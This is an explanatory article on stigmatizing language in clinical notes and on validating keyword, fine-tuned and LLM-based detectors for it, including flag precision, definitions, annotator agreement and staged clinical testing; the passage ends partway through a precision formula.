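# Human oversight and responsible deployment of language-model tools that monitor clinical notes

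## Clinical notes, stigmatizing language and the tools that look for it

A clinical note is a health worker's written account of an encounter with a patient. It records what the patient reported, what the examination and tests showed, what the writer thinks is wrong and what should happen next. Standard types include the history and physical, which is the long note written at admission; the progress note, which records how the patient is doing during a stay or at a visit; and the discharge summary, which is written at the end of a stay. In the United States, nearly all notes are now stored in electronic health records, and much of their content is free text.

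Some clinical notes contain stigmatizing language, which is wording that casts doubt on patients, blames them or describes them in demeaning terms. Researchers have built programs that search for it, and a hospital can now use a large language model (LLM) for the same job. An LLM is a model trained on very large amounts of text that can classify or write text when instructed. A detector is a program that reads a note, or part of one, and labels it stigmatizing or not. A flag is a label that marks a passage or note as stigmatizing. Before a hospital acts on flags, someone has to define the label, test the detector, decide who checks its output and limit how that output is used.

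### Who writes notes and who reads them

Physicians, trainees, nurses, pharmacists and social workers write clinical notes. They write partly for themselves. *New U.S. Law Mandates Access to Clinical Notes* (2020) lists serving as a memory aid for diagnostic thinking among the note's long-standing purposes. They write mostly for colleagues, such as the doctor on the next shift or a specialist who has never met the patient. Billing staff also read the notes.

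Record software lets a writer copy an earlier note into a new one and edit it, which is known as copying forward. This saves time, but it repeats old wording along with old facts. If a resident calls a patient a "poor historian" on Monday, the phrase can reappear in each daily note through Friday even if nobody has reconsidered it. A detector could then flag the same remark five times, so a count of flags can overstate how often anyone made the judgment.

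Patients have only recently become readers of clinical notes. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 led to a federal rule against "information blocking", meaning practices likely to interfere with access to electronic health information. The rule took effect in April 2021 and at first covered eight types of note, including progress notes, consultation notes and discharge summaries. On October 6, 2022, it expanded to all electronic health information in the records that providers use to make decisions about a person. It excludes psychotherapy notes and material that a provider compiles for legal proceedings. It covers nursing and pharmacy notes, according to *FAQ Topics* (2021), guidance from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which wrote the rule.

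A provider that withholds a note must show that one of nine exceptions applies, such as preventing harm to the patient. The American College of Physicians' *Things to Know about Information Blocking* advises doctors to treat every request as "share unless". Software developers and information exchanges risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to OpenNotes, a note-sharing movement based at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Clinicians and hospitals face disincentives through federal payment programs. These duties are still in force. ONC's October 2026 rule on certifying record software postponed any decision on information blocking, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). A separate privacy rule will halve providers' time to answer a patient's formal request for records, from 30 days to 15. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy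 Rule* (Pennic, 2026) puts the compliance date in mid-July 2027.

In a survey of 22,959 patients across three health systems, about one in ten felt judged or offended by something in their notes, according to *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* (Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues, 2024), a review of nine studies. In a survey of clinicians cited in the 2020 article on the new law, 22% thought open notes had made their notes less valuable. The article warns that writing to please patients could push clinicians toward coded language. Coded language would also be harder for a detector to find.

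### Doubt, blame and demeaning description

The most useful catalogue of examples is *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records*, by Park, Saha and colleagues (2021). They read 600 notes by 138 physicians at one internal medicine clinic, picked out every passage that seemed to express a feeling about the patient, and sorted the negative ones into five overlapping categories. Three broad kinds of language account for most of what those categories describe.

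The most studied kind of stigmatizing language casts doubt on what the patient says. "He claims that nicotine patches don't work for him" reports the same fact as "nicotine patches have not worked for him", but "claims" encourages the reader to disbelieve it. Quotation marks can also cast doubt, as in a note that a patient takes albuterol for "chronic bronchitis".

Blaming language presents a fact about treatment as a fault in the patient's character. One physician wrote that a patient "had neglected to refill her blood pressure medication". Park and colleagues would not have counted the sentence as stigmatizing if it had simply said that she had not been taking the drug.

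A demeaning description belittles the patient, as when a physician recorded that a bandage had got "a li'l wet". The spelling mocks the way the patient speaks and gives the next reader no information about the wound.

### Evidence that the wording matters

An experiment published in 2018 tested whether stigmatizing wording changes what the next clinician does. Anna Goddu and colleagues recruited 413 medical students and residents at one urban academic medical center, 54% of those they invited. Each read one of two chart notes, assigned at random, about the same invented patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease who comes to the emergency department in a pain crisis. The researchers assembled the stigmatizing note from phrases in real charts and wrote the neutral one themselves. The medical facts were identical, but there were about twenty differences between the notes. For example,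 in the stigmatizing note the patient's pain is "still a 10" and he refuses his oxygen mask, while in the neutral note he still has 10/10 pain and is not tolerating the mask.

All participants then rated their attitude to the patient on a scale from 7 to 35, with higher scores being warmer. Residents, who made up 43.5% of the sample, also chose a first pain treatment from four options and decided how to adjust it after reading a nurse's entry from an hour later. The researchers combined the two choices into a score from 2 to 7, with higher scores meaning stronger treatment. Attitude scores averaged 20.3 for readers of the stigmatizing note and 25.1 for readers of the neutral note. Among residents, treatment scores averaged 4.7 and 5.3, respectively. Both differences were statistically significant at p < 0.001. The journal corrected the paper's figures in October 2018, and older copies of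 the abstract show different ones.

The random assignment makes this good evidence that wording alone can shift a reader's attitude and prescribing, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect on a ward. The patient was fictional, the participants were trainees at one center, and the note contained more stigmatizing phrases than most real notes would. The design also did not separate the effect of doubt from that of blame. Some of the differences in wording were very small. *Beyond Words*, a July 2026 paper on teaching with these two notes, contrasts a patient "with 10/10 pain" with one "stating he has 10/10 pain", and many clinicians would call both phrases neutral.

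In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), mostly at Johns Hopkins, examined how common such wording is and which patients it is used about. They ran a detector over 13,065,081 notes from a mid-Atlantic health system. The notes dated from 2016 to 2023 and covered about 1.5 million patients and 12,027 clinicians in emergency medicine, internal medicine, obstetrics and gynecology, and surgery. The study looked only at wording about credibility, which could undermine a patient's sincerity ("claims", "insists", "adamant", "malingering", drug seeking) or competence ("poor historian"), or support competence ("good historian").

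Wording that undermined the patient's credibility appeared in 106,523 notes (0.82%). The odds were 1.55 times as high in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients. This ratio fell to 1.46 after adjustment for age, gender, insurance and use of an interpreter, and to 1.29 after further adjustment for substance use disorder, severe mental illness, department and type of clinician. Because the wording is rare, a ratio of 1.29 means it appeared in roughly 29% more notes about Black patients than about otherwise similar White patients. The odds ratio was higher for wording that undermined the patient's competence (1.50) than for wording that undermined their sincerity (1.16). Notes about Black patients were also less likely to describe the patient as a good historian (0.82). Compared with notes about White patients, notes about Hispanic patients did not differ overall, and notes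 about Asian patients were less likely to contain undermining language (0.85).

However, terms for drug or narcotic seeking were less common in notes about Black patients. The researchers suspect that clinicians avoid these terms because they know the stereotype.

The study shows a difference in what clinicians write, but it cannot establish whether a particular clinician was biased or a particular doubt was justified, and Beach and colleagues do not claim that it can. The phrase "poor historian" may reflect a clinician's failure to take a good history as much as a patient's failure to give one. The comparison also depends on the detector making mistakes at the same rate for every racial group, which the researchers consider likely.

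### How a detector works

A detector has to distinguish between uses of the same word, as two sentences from the Johns Hopkins study show. "He insists he has stopped drinking" casts doubt on the patient's honesty, but "He insists on being seen by a cardiologist" does not, though it may make him look demanding.

The simplest detector is a keyword list. The program searches each note for any form of the listed words and flags every match. If "insist" is on the list, a sentence containing "insists" or "insisted" gets a flag. A note that the patient's pain is "still a 10" does not, because none of its words are on the list. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) used this method, with terms drawn partly from professional guidance on diabetes, drug use and pain. It found stigmatizing language in one in 40 hospital admission notes,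 and in one in 15 for patients with diabetes. A big advantage of a keyword list is that anyone can see why it produced a flag.

A fine-tuned classifier takes the surrounding words into account. Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples that people have labelled for the task. The Johns Hopkins group collected more than 10,000 excerpts containing listed terms, 2,337 of them about credibility, and at least two reviewers coded each one. The reviewers agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers trained the model on 70% of the excerpts, refined it on 20% and tested it on the other 10%.

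The researchers started from Clinical BERT, a model that had already learned the patterns of clinical text. It turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, so "insists" gets different numbers before "he has stopped drinking" than before "on being seen". The classifier then converts these numbers into a probability for each label, and training adjusts the model to bring the probabilities closer to the reviewers' decisions. A well-trained classifier should flag the first phrase but not the second. The Johns Hopkins model labelled 92% of excerpts correctly, but it saw only excerpts selected by the word list, so it could not detect doubt expressed in other words.

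A hospital can prompt an LLM to find stigmatizing language without a word list or training on the task, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. The prompt contains the hospital's definition, perhaps a few labelled sentences, the passage and a request for a label. Putting the guidance in the prompt is called in-context learning. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, published in August 2025, tests this approach.

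Which of the two sentences the LLM flags now depends heavily on the definition it is given. An LLM told to find doubt should flag only the drinking sentence. One told to find any stigmatizing language may reasonably flag both, since Park and colleagues count portrayals of a "difficult patient" as negative language. It can also flag "still a 10". The hospital doesn't have to label thousands of training examples, but it still needs some labelled notes to check how well the LLM works.

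### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose a hospital runs a detector over 10,000 notes, and reviewers who read all of them find 100 that are stigmatizing. These numbers are invented.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stigmatizing | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not stigmatizing | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

- Prevalence is the share of notes that really are stigmatizing under the definition in use: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
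- Sensitivity is the share of stigmatizing notes that the detector flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of non-stigmatizing notes that it leaves unflagged: 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%.
- Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct: 90 of 585, or 15%.

Sensitivity and specificity are both high here, yet five flags in six are wrong. There are so many non-stigmatizing notes that wrongly flagging even 5% of them produces far more false flags than the 90 correct ones. If half of the 10,000 notes were stigmatizing, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of 95%.

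Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, hides the problem. It is 95% in the table, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 99%, so researchers often report macro F1 instead. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and sensitivity, 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity), and it is low if either one is low. Macro F1 is the average of the class scores, with rare and common classes weighted equally. In the table, F1 is 0.26 for stigmatizing notes and 0.97 for the others, which gives a macro F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.50 for the detector that never flags anything.

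The Johns Hopkins models scored between 0.70 and 0.89. Barcelona and colleagues describe a classifier by Sun and colleagues that sorted sentences with words such as "refused" and "agitated" into negative, positive and out-of-context uses, with a macro F1 of 0.935. Both teams tested their models on text that already contained a listed term, which has a different mix of classes from a hospital's full set of notes.

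Published prevalence figures vary widely. The Johns Hopkins credibility terms appeared in 0.82% of notes, while the August 2025 paper on prompting cites a large study that found stigmatizing language in 42.8% to 59.1% of notes, depending on the type. Much of that gap probably comes from how broadly each study defines stigmatizing language, which researchers dispute. A hospital cannot work out how many of its flags will be wrong until it knows its own prevalence.

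### Where a detector can sit

So far, researchers have mostly run detectors on stored notes. Himmelstein, Sun, Beach and their colleagues all did this and reported totals and ratios. No flags reached the clinicians who wrote the notes or the patients described in them. Errors in single notes matter less in this kind of research, as long as they do not affect one group of patients more than others.

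A periodic audit also uses stored notes, but for management purposes. A hospital might run the detector every quarter to compare departments or check whether a training course changed anything. When the report covers a single ward or a named clinician, a few wrong flags can change the results, and copied-forward text becomes important.

Barcelona and colleagues suggest building detectors into documentation systems to warn clinicians "or their supervisors", who are very different audiences. An alert on a draft can benefit patients because the clinician can fix a phrase before the patient sees it. ONC says that draft notes may not be appropriate to share until they are final, although a draft that clinicians use to make decisions about a patient can fall under the sharing rule.

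When an LLM rewrites a phrase automatically, the writer no longer has to consider it. For example, the LLM replaces "he insists he has stopped drinking" with "he reports that he has stopped drinking", either in the draft or as it composes a note from a recorded consultation. Beach and colleagues recommend that developers program note-writing tools to avoid doubting language from the start, but say they do not want to stop clinicians from recording doubt when they have grounds for it. If this patient smelled of alcohol and the clinician hinted at that only with the word "insists", the rewrite removes the hint.

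## What counts as stigmatizing, and who decides

Whether a detector should flag "insists" depends on its definition of stigmatizing language. Stigmatizing language is wording that casts doubt on, blames or demeans a patient, so two notes can record the same fact in different words and get different labels. Harsh words about a procedure or test do not count, because they are not about the patient.

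The word "difficult" shows why both conditions matter. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language in Clinical Notes* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from hospital notes. In "Pediatrics was in attendance due to a difficult extraction," the word describes a birth. In "He was a difficult historian given underlying history of severe alcohol abuse," it describes a man and turns the trouble of taking his history into a personal trait. The writer may have had good reason to warn the next reader that the history was unreliable, but "He was drowsy and could not remember when he was last admitted" would give the same warning without the label.

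### Facts, quotations, old diagnoses and private bias

"Noncompliant" is a harder case. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four published word lists that together held 321 different terms. Only 45 terms were on two or more lists, and just three were on all four: "unwilling", "noncompliant" and "nonadherent". Doctors have to record what these three words describe, since a stronger drug is the wrong response when a patient's blood pressure is high because they haven't taken their tablets.

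*Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* acknowledges that clinicians may struggle to document care accurately without words such as "nonadherence". Zhou and colleagues suggest recording the behavior itself, such as how many days the patient took the medicine. "Took insulin on three of the last seven days, could not afford a refill" is an accurate negative finding that blames nobody. "Noncompliant with insulin regimen" is stigmatizing because it gives the next doctor less information and attributes the problem to the patient.

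Researchers disagree about which language is stigmatizing. Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying stigmatizing and positive/preferred language in obstetric clinical notes*, include both "poor effort with pushing" and "she does not use drugs or smoke but drinks 6x week". The first is a judgment of the woman, but the second reports alcohol use that her obstetrician needs to know about. A detector trained to flag it would discourage clinicians from writing it down.

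Quotation marks need their own rule because clinicians can use them to preserve a patient's account or to mock it. A patient's exact words are worth keeping when they carry clinical information, as "the worst headache of my life" does. Barcelona and colleagues cite a note in which the patient "states that the wound 'busted open'". Compared with "the wound reopened", the quotation adds only the patient's way of speaking.

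Old diagnostic terms can stigmatize patients even when the clinician intends no judgment. American psychiatry dropped "substance abuse" as a diagnosis in 2013, but "abuse" survives in billing codes and note templates, and a clinician may insert it with one click. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites an experiment in which clinicians who read "substance abuser" were more likely to blame the patient, and to favor punishment over treatment, than those who read "person with substance use disorder". The remedy is to change the template. A detector that labels these terms separately will not attribute to each clinician hundreds of phrases that the software supplied.

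A flag also can't show what a clinician privately thinks. A prejudiced doctor can write neutral notes, and an exhausted one can call a patient "argumentative" after a bad night. Landi and colleagues write that emotionally loaded wording may come from burnout or a strained relationship as well as from assumptions about a social group.

Finally, some notes describe stigma that patients experience elsewhere. Chen, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting HIV-Related Stigma in Clinical Narratives Using Large Language Models*, searched for such passages in the notes of people with HIV at the University of Florida's health system. One of their examples is "She has NOT disclosed her diagnosis to anyone". The clinician was recording the patient's fear, so a detector of stigmatizing language should not flag the sentence, but an LLM given a vague prompt to find "stigma" could easily do so.

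The Florida label was hard to apply. The team used 91 keywords to pull out 779,702 candidate sentences, and reviewers read 1,332 of them. Their initial agreement was only 0.286 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance. After experts settled the disputes, 230 sentences remained. The best model, a fine-tuned version of the clinical language model GatorTron, sorted those 230 into four types, such as worry about disclosure and negative self-image. Its micro F1, an F1 score computed after pooling the decisions for all four types, was 0.62. People had already confirmed that every sentence was about stigma, so the model was not tested on finding such sentences among ordinary ones.

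### One word in two hospitals

Landi and colleagues, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, built their label in two stages. They first collected 62 terms from earlier studies, leaving out words aimed at particular social groups. A maternal-fetal medicine fellow, a nurse practitioner, a nursing doctoral student and a medical student rated each term twice on a five-point scale, once for how stigmatizing it was and once for how privileging, meaning how much it favored the patient, as "pleasant" does.

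The four raters agreed 80% of the time on whether terms were stigmatizing but only 48% of the time on whether they were privileging. Compliments are probably harder to judge because they reveal what the writer expected. "Groomed" scored strongly on both scales, and a doctor who remarks that a patient is well groomed may have expected otherwise. The researchers kept the 55 terms with a clear enough average score on at least one scale.

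In the second stage they extracted short passages around these terms. They drew 1,015 at random from delivery notes at Mount Sinai. Another 275, five for each term, came from discharge notes at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, part of the public research collection MIMIC-IV. Three annotators with clinical expertise marked the passages as stigmatizing, privileging or neutral. They were to choose neutral when the term referred to someone other than the patient or to no one, or belonged to template text. On 100 passages that all three labelled, their agreement was 0.86 on Gwet's AC2, which also corrects for chance. All 100 came from the delivery notes, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on the Boston passages.

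Several words changed class between the two sets. "Angry" was always stigmatizing in the delivery notes but sometimes neutral in the Boston notes. "Believes" was always neutral in the delivery notes but sometimes stigmatizing in the Boston notes. The annotators marked "argumentative" as stigmatizing in a delivery note about a woman refusing a cesarean, but neutral in a Boston note where a man's wife "relates that he has been increasingly argumentative".

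Landi and colleagues attribute these shifts to differences between specialties and hospitals, but some have a simpler cause. A "difficult extraction" is neutral in any department because the adjective describes a procedure, and a written rule can cover such cases without requiring knowledge of obstetrics. Other shifts may reflect uneven labelling. The annotators treated the wife's remark as neutral but marked as stigmatizing a Boston note that a man had been "unwilling to eat or get out of bed lately as per the daughter", although both sentences report what a relative said about the patient. Unless a definition specifies how to treat relatives' remarks, annotators will each decide for themselves.

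The researchers then trained models on 60% of the delivery passages and tested them on text not used in training. The best was a GatorTron model with 345 million parameters, small by current standards, whose input was each passage together with the listed term to be classified. Its macro F1 was 0.957 on other delivery passages and 0.660 on the Boston passages, a fall of 31%, although the paper's abstract gives 44%. The model often made mistakes when a word belonged to a class it never had in the training data, as with the neutral uses of "angry". Many other mistakes involved psychiatric evaluations.

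Prompting did not avoid the problem. Llama 3.3, a general LLM with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.34 on the delivery passages with a plain instruction and 0.78 when the prompt also named the term to judge. An automated search for better instructions and examples raised that to 0.84, but the resulting prompt scored 0.59 on the Boston passages. The jump from 0.34 to 0.78 matters because judging a word that someone has already pointed out is much easier than finding stigmatizing wording in a whole note.

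A GatorTron model trained on the Boston passages had a smaller drop when it was applied to delivery notes, from 0.80 to 0.71. Landi and colleagues conclude that variety of specialties in the training data matters more than the choice of hospital. The evidence for that is thin, because the Boston test set held only about 55 passages, which gives the 0.80 a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.91. Hospital and specialty also changed together in every comparison, so their effects can't be separated. The drop from 0.957 to 0.660 is still a strong warning against using a label from another department without checking it.

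### How closely annotators agree

Agreement between people varies even more than the models' scores. *Efficient Detection* used 5,043 sentences from Boston discharge summaries, all containing a listed term. A clinician and two research assistants labelled them, two people to each sentence, with a kappa above 0.9. Under their narrow rule, a sentence was stigmatizing if it cast the patient's behavior in a negative light, but not if it described the behavior neutrally, acknowledged a barrier to care or showed empathy.

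In *Semantic Similarity Search Approach to Extract Exemplars of Stigmatizing and Positive Language*, Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues (2026) describe how four trained annotators reviewed 1,771 complete obstetric notes. Two annotators read each note and looked for examples of several categories of language, including "difficult patient", "disapproval" and "unilateral/authoritarian decisions". They agreed 72% of the time (kappa 0.4) and resolved their disagreements through long discussion. When the same four people later checked 1,000 short passages that a program had matched to known examples, their kappa rose to 0.71.

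These coefficients are not strictly comparable, but it makes sense that people agree more when they judge one marked phrase against a narrow rule than when they search a whole note for broad categories. A hospital that wants a detector to read whole notes needs the kind of judgment on which its own reviewers will agree least.

### Why estimates run from under 1% to over half

Published prevalence figures also depend on definitions. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language* reports stigmatizing language in 2.5% of admission notes (1,197 of 48,651) at one academic medical center in 2018. That figure can hardly include every word in the paper's own table, which gives 25,899 uses of "failure" and 16,153 of "controlled". Both are ordinary words in phrases like "heart failure" and "well controlled". A hospital that flagged every match to the whole list would get a far higher figure.

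The range of 42.8% to 59.1% comes from *The Incidence and Disparities in Use of Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes* (2023), by Scott Weiner and colleagues. *Efficient Detection* repeats it without mentioning that Weiner's team studied only patients with substance-related diagnoses. The team looked for terms that the US National Institute on Drug Abuse advises against, and the most common matches were "abuse" and "substance abuse". Of all 546,309 notes, 18.4% contained such terms. The higher figures are for histories and physicals, consultation notes and discharge summaries, where a doctor would normally list a substance-related diagnosis. Nurses used the terms in 4.1% of their notes and physician assistants in 46.9%.

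Gogia, Li and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choices in *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, a study of New York City's public hospitals. They searched 15 million notes for nine plainly negative terms, including "belligerent", "hysterical" and "difficult patient", and left out disease-specific terms and anything built into templates or diagnosis names. They found the nine terms in 0.6% of notes, which they consider an underestimate. The hospitals are now replacing "substance abuse" with "substance misuse" in common templates, which would not affect a count of those nine terms.

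Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues (2025), in *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, ran a fine-tuned classifier over the notes of 18,646 women admitted to give birth at two hospitals, and found stigmatizing language in the records of 49.3%. Their categories cover refusals of care, recorded drug use and "complained of itching on palms/soles". Such itching can be a sign of a liver disorder of pregnancy, and "complained of" is a stock phrase in medicine. Only 16 women had a note that questioned their credibility. The 49.3% also depends on counting by woman, since each had about 11 notes and one match in any of them was enough.

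| Study | Whose notes | What counted | Share of notes | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gogia and colleagues | Adults at New York City public hospitals | Nine plainly negative terms | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* | Admissions to one academic center | Terms about diabetes, substance use and pain | 2.5% | – |
| Weiner and colleagues | Patients with substance-related diagnoses | Terms the drug abuse institute advises against | 18.4% | 61.6% |
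| Hulchafo and colleagues | Women admitted to give birth | Broad categories, including refusals and drug use | – | 49.3% |

Both the patients and the definitions differ, so the table cannot isolate the effect of either. The two sets of Boston passages come closer to isolating the effect of the definition, because both consist of text around listed terms in discharge notes from the same hospital. Annotators marked 64% of passages as stigmatizing in the set used for *Efficient Detection* and 27% in Landi's. Different terms and labelling rules must account for most of that gap. A hospital that needs to know its own prevalence of stigmatizing language therefore has to count under its own definition.

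### Whose judgment sets the label

Professional bodies wrote several of the word lists, and researchers and clinicians labelled the passages. Patients do not always see the same problems as clinicians, and Landi and colleagues acknowledge that their label captures only the clinician's point of view.

In *Understanding Patient-Reported Offenses in Electronic Health Records*, Simola, Kujala and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of Finland's national patient portal and let them decide what "offended" meant. Of the 4,590 who answered, 13.4% had felt offended by something in their record. The share was 25.4% among those who had received mental health care but no cancer care. Only 0.37% of the people invited took part, and those with a grievance had more reason to answer, so these shares may be too high for patients in general.

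Of the 502 people who explained what had offended them, 25% mentioned errors, 17% disrespectful writing, 12% unnecessary information and 7% the choice of words. One person objected to "a schizophrenic" where the note could have referred to a person with schizophrenia. Another asked why a psychiatric diagnosis came up in a visit about a plaster for a knee. A tool that checks wording won't catch factual errors, and it will probably miss a true, politely phrased diagnosis that doesn't belong in the note. Offense is a broader idea than stigma, but a hospital that hopes to stop upsetting patients should know that most of these complaints fall outside what is labeled stigmatizing.

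Patients also notice terms that clinicians regard as neutral. Vanka, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes*, held focus groups with 27 patients, physicians, teachers and residents. One patient had lost weight but still found "morbidly obese" in every note, including those about an unrelated infection. In the residents' group, one participant advised replacing "complains" with "reports", and another wanted notes to describe the barriers a patient faces instead of summing them up in one word.

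In *From Context to Care*, a commentary on *Efficient Detection*, Haldar, Bear Don't Walk and Akter (2025) argue that patients and communities should help build these tools. They also ask researchers to state the backgrounds and assumptions they bring to the labelling. Their example is a note that a patient uses tobacco in cultural ceremonies and has received advice on the dangers of smoking. The wording is polite and might look like routine health advice to a clinician, but the patient may read it as a judgment on a religious or cultural practice. They add that no single wording is correct, since members of the same community can disagree about which terms are respectful.

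Clinicians reasonably reply that they must be able to apply the definition consistently, whoever chooses it. A doctor cannot follow a rule that depends on how each reader will feel, and a hospital cannot test a detector against reviewers who contradict one another. Even experts disagree over small words. The Columbia obstetric codebook, which Scroggins and colleagues used, lists "states" as a preferred way to convey a patient's view, while the teaching paper *Beyond Words* treats "stating" as stigmatizing.

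Agreement among clinicians is weak evidence that a label is right. People who learned the same stock phrases in training will tend to agree that "complains of" is harmless, so their kappa will be high whether or not patients mind the phrase. Patients, including people from the groups that such wording affects most, can help decide what the definition covers and choose its examples. Clinicians trained as reviewers can then apply it to sample notes, and the hospital can drop or rewrite any category on which they keep disagreeing. Simola and colleagues recommend this kind of joint work for word lists, though they did not test it.

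A hospital can drop a category from the detector, leaving "states" and "complains of" unflagged, and still discourage those words in its writing guidance. But a narrow label will cause the detector to miss sentences like the one about ceremonial tobacco, in which no single word is stigmatizing.

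## Clinical validation before use

Once a hospital has settled on a definition, it can test a detector against it. People and the detector label the same set of notes, and a test score measures how often they agree. Clinical validation goes beyond this score to determine whether the tool works well enough for its intended use, meaning the stated purpose, users and consequences for which the hospital would approve it. Some mistakes that are acceptable in a detector that counts phrases for a yearly report would be intolerable in an alert on every draft note.

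### Five stages

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), a review of tools for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, lays out a path from stored data to live use that suits detectors too. Its last step, surveillance after launch, comes after validation. The earlier steps look like this when a hospital applies them to a detector:

| Stage | What happens | What it can show |
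|---|---|---|
| Held-out notes | Researchers test the detector on labelled notes that they kept out of its training | Whether it learned the label, for notes like those it was built on |
| External validation | They test it on labelled notes from a hospital or specialty it was not built on | Whether it still works with other writers, templates and patients |
| Silent mode | The hospital runs it on live notes while nobody in the clinic sees its output | How many flags it raises, how many are right and whether the software copes |
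| Supervised pilot | A few clinicians see the flags, and staff follow what they do with them | Whether people understand the flags, act on them or ignore them |
| Trial | The hospital gives the tool to some clinicians or wards, chosen at random | Whether notes improve and patients benefit |

Nearly all published work on detectors stops at the first two rows. Even for those, a score depends on which text the researchers test on. Walker, Thorne and colleagues (2024), in *CARE-SD*, searched 18 million sentences from intensive care notes for words that label patients or cast doubt on them. They dropped "difficult", "aggressive" and "suspicious" from their list because so many matches described an illness or a clinical situation. This was a sensible way to collect useful examples, but it means that their classifiers (macro F1 of 0.79 for labels and 0.84 for doubt) were not tested on some of the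 most ambiguous words.

Copied text can also inflate a held-out score. If Monday's progress note is in the training set and Tuesday's copy of it is in the test set, the detector is tested on text it was trained on. Researchers can avoid this by keeping all notes from one hospital stay, or preferably one patient, on the same side of the split.

### The addiction-care study

Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, tested one detector on a full set of outside notes and on an artificially balanced subset of it. This makes their study unusually informative about how far a test score can be trusted.

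Researchers looked for stigmatizing language about alcohol and drugs in intensive care notes. Their main source was MIMIC-III, a public collection from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center covering 2001 to 2012. They searched 2,083,180 progress notes for terms that the US National Institute on Drug Abuse advises against, such as "addict", and found 42,641 notes containing at least one. They sorted these notes with written criteria, including whether the term was in quotation marks and who was speaking. A note that a patient felt "stinking drunk" did not count, because the words were the patient's own. An addiction specialist reviewed notes that the criteria could not settle.

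This left 38,552 notes labelled stigmatizing and 4,089 that used a listed term harmlessly. The researchers added 34,463 randomly chosen notes with no listed term and labelled them all non-stigmatizing, for a total of 77,104.

The keyword search therefore limited what could count as stigmatizing. A note that a patient "insists he only had two beers" would count as non-stigmatizing unless it also contained a listed term. The most common terms were "etoh abuse" (etoh is shorthand for alcohol), in 16,630 notes, and "alcohol abuse", in 11,848. Both are old diagnostic terms that remain in use through templates and billing codes. A high score on this test shows that a detector recognizes such terms and can tell when they are harmless, but it is weak evidence that the detector can find language that expresses doubt or blame.

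Sethi and colleagues compared five methods:

- Keyword search flagged any note containing a word on the list.
- A plain prompt asked an LLM whether the note contained stigmatizing language about substance use.
- In-context learning added the institute's guidance, 14 entries in all, to the prompt.
- Retrieval added only the five guidance entries most similar to the note, drawn from a longer list.
- Fine-tuning trained the LLM on about 54,000 of the labelled notes.

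The LLM was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a small model with public weights from Meta. For the three prompting methods, the researchers cut long notes into overlapping pieces and flagged the whole note if the LLM flagged any piece, so a long note had more chances of a false flag than a short one.

These are the macro F1 scores for the three most relevant methods. The hard subset contains only notes with a listed term, so the detector has to rely on context.

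| Method | Held-out notes (11,586) | Hard subset (6,889) | Outside notes, balanced (4,144) | All outside notes (288,130) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keyword search | 0.680 | 0.340 | 0.849 | 0.699 |
| In-context learning | 0.890 | 0.690 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 0.970 | 0.896 | 0.978 | 0.759 |

Retrieval did about as well as in-context learning on the held-out notes but took 46 seconds per note instead of three. The plain prompt scored about 0.05 lower.

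The gap in macro F1 between the fine-tuned LLM (0.970) and the keyword baseline (0.680) exaggerates how much an LLM adds to a well-built word list. The labels began with a keyword search that found 42,641 notes. A program that flagged exactly those notes would have been wrong about only the 4,089 harmless ones, for a macro F1 of about 0.95. The baseline was probably cruder than that search. It split notes at the spaces and compared one word at a time, so it could miss two-word terms or a word followed by a comma. The hard subset is better evidence for the LLM, because no word list can separate a "junky" cough from a "junkie".

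The outside notes came from intensive care at the University of Wisconsin between 2009 and 2020. The researchers labelled them the same way and found 2,072 stigmatizing notes among 288,130, or 0.72%. They made the balanced set by combining those 2,072 with an equal number of the others. They tested only keyword search and the fine-tuned model on these notes. Sethi and colleagues nonetheless recommend in-context learning alongside fine-tuning for real-time alerts, so a hospital that chose in-context learning would have no outside result to rely on.

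Testing a tool at another hospital is also a limited test when both sets of notes come from intensive care. Landi and colleagues' detector lost much of its accuracy when both the hospital and the specialty changed. Accuracy can depend on the type of note too. In research described in George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased* (2026), LLMs classified 69% of emergency notes correctly but only 56% of plan-of-care notes.

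### How many flags are right

The fine-tuned model's score fell from 0.978 to 0.759 between two sets of notes from the same hospital. Precision explains the fall, and it follows from the detector's sensitivity, its specificity and the prevalence:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

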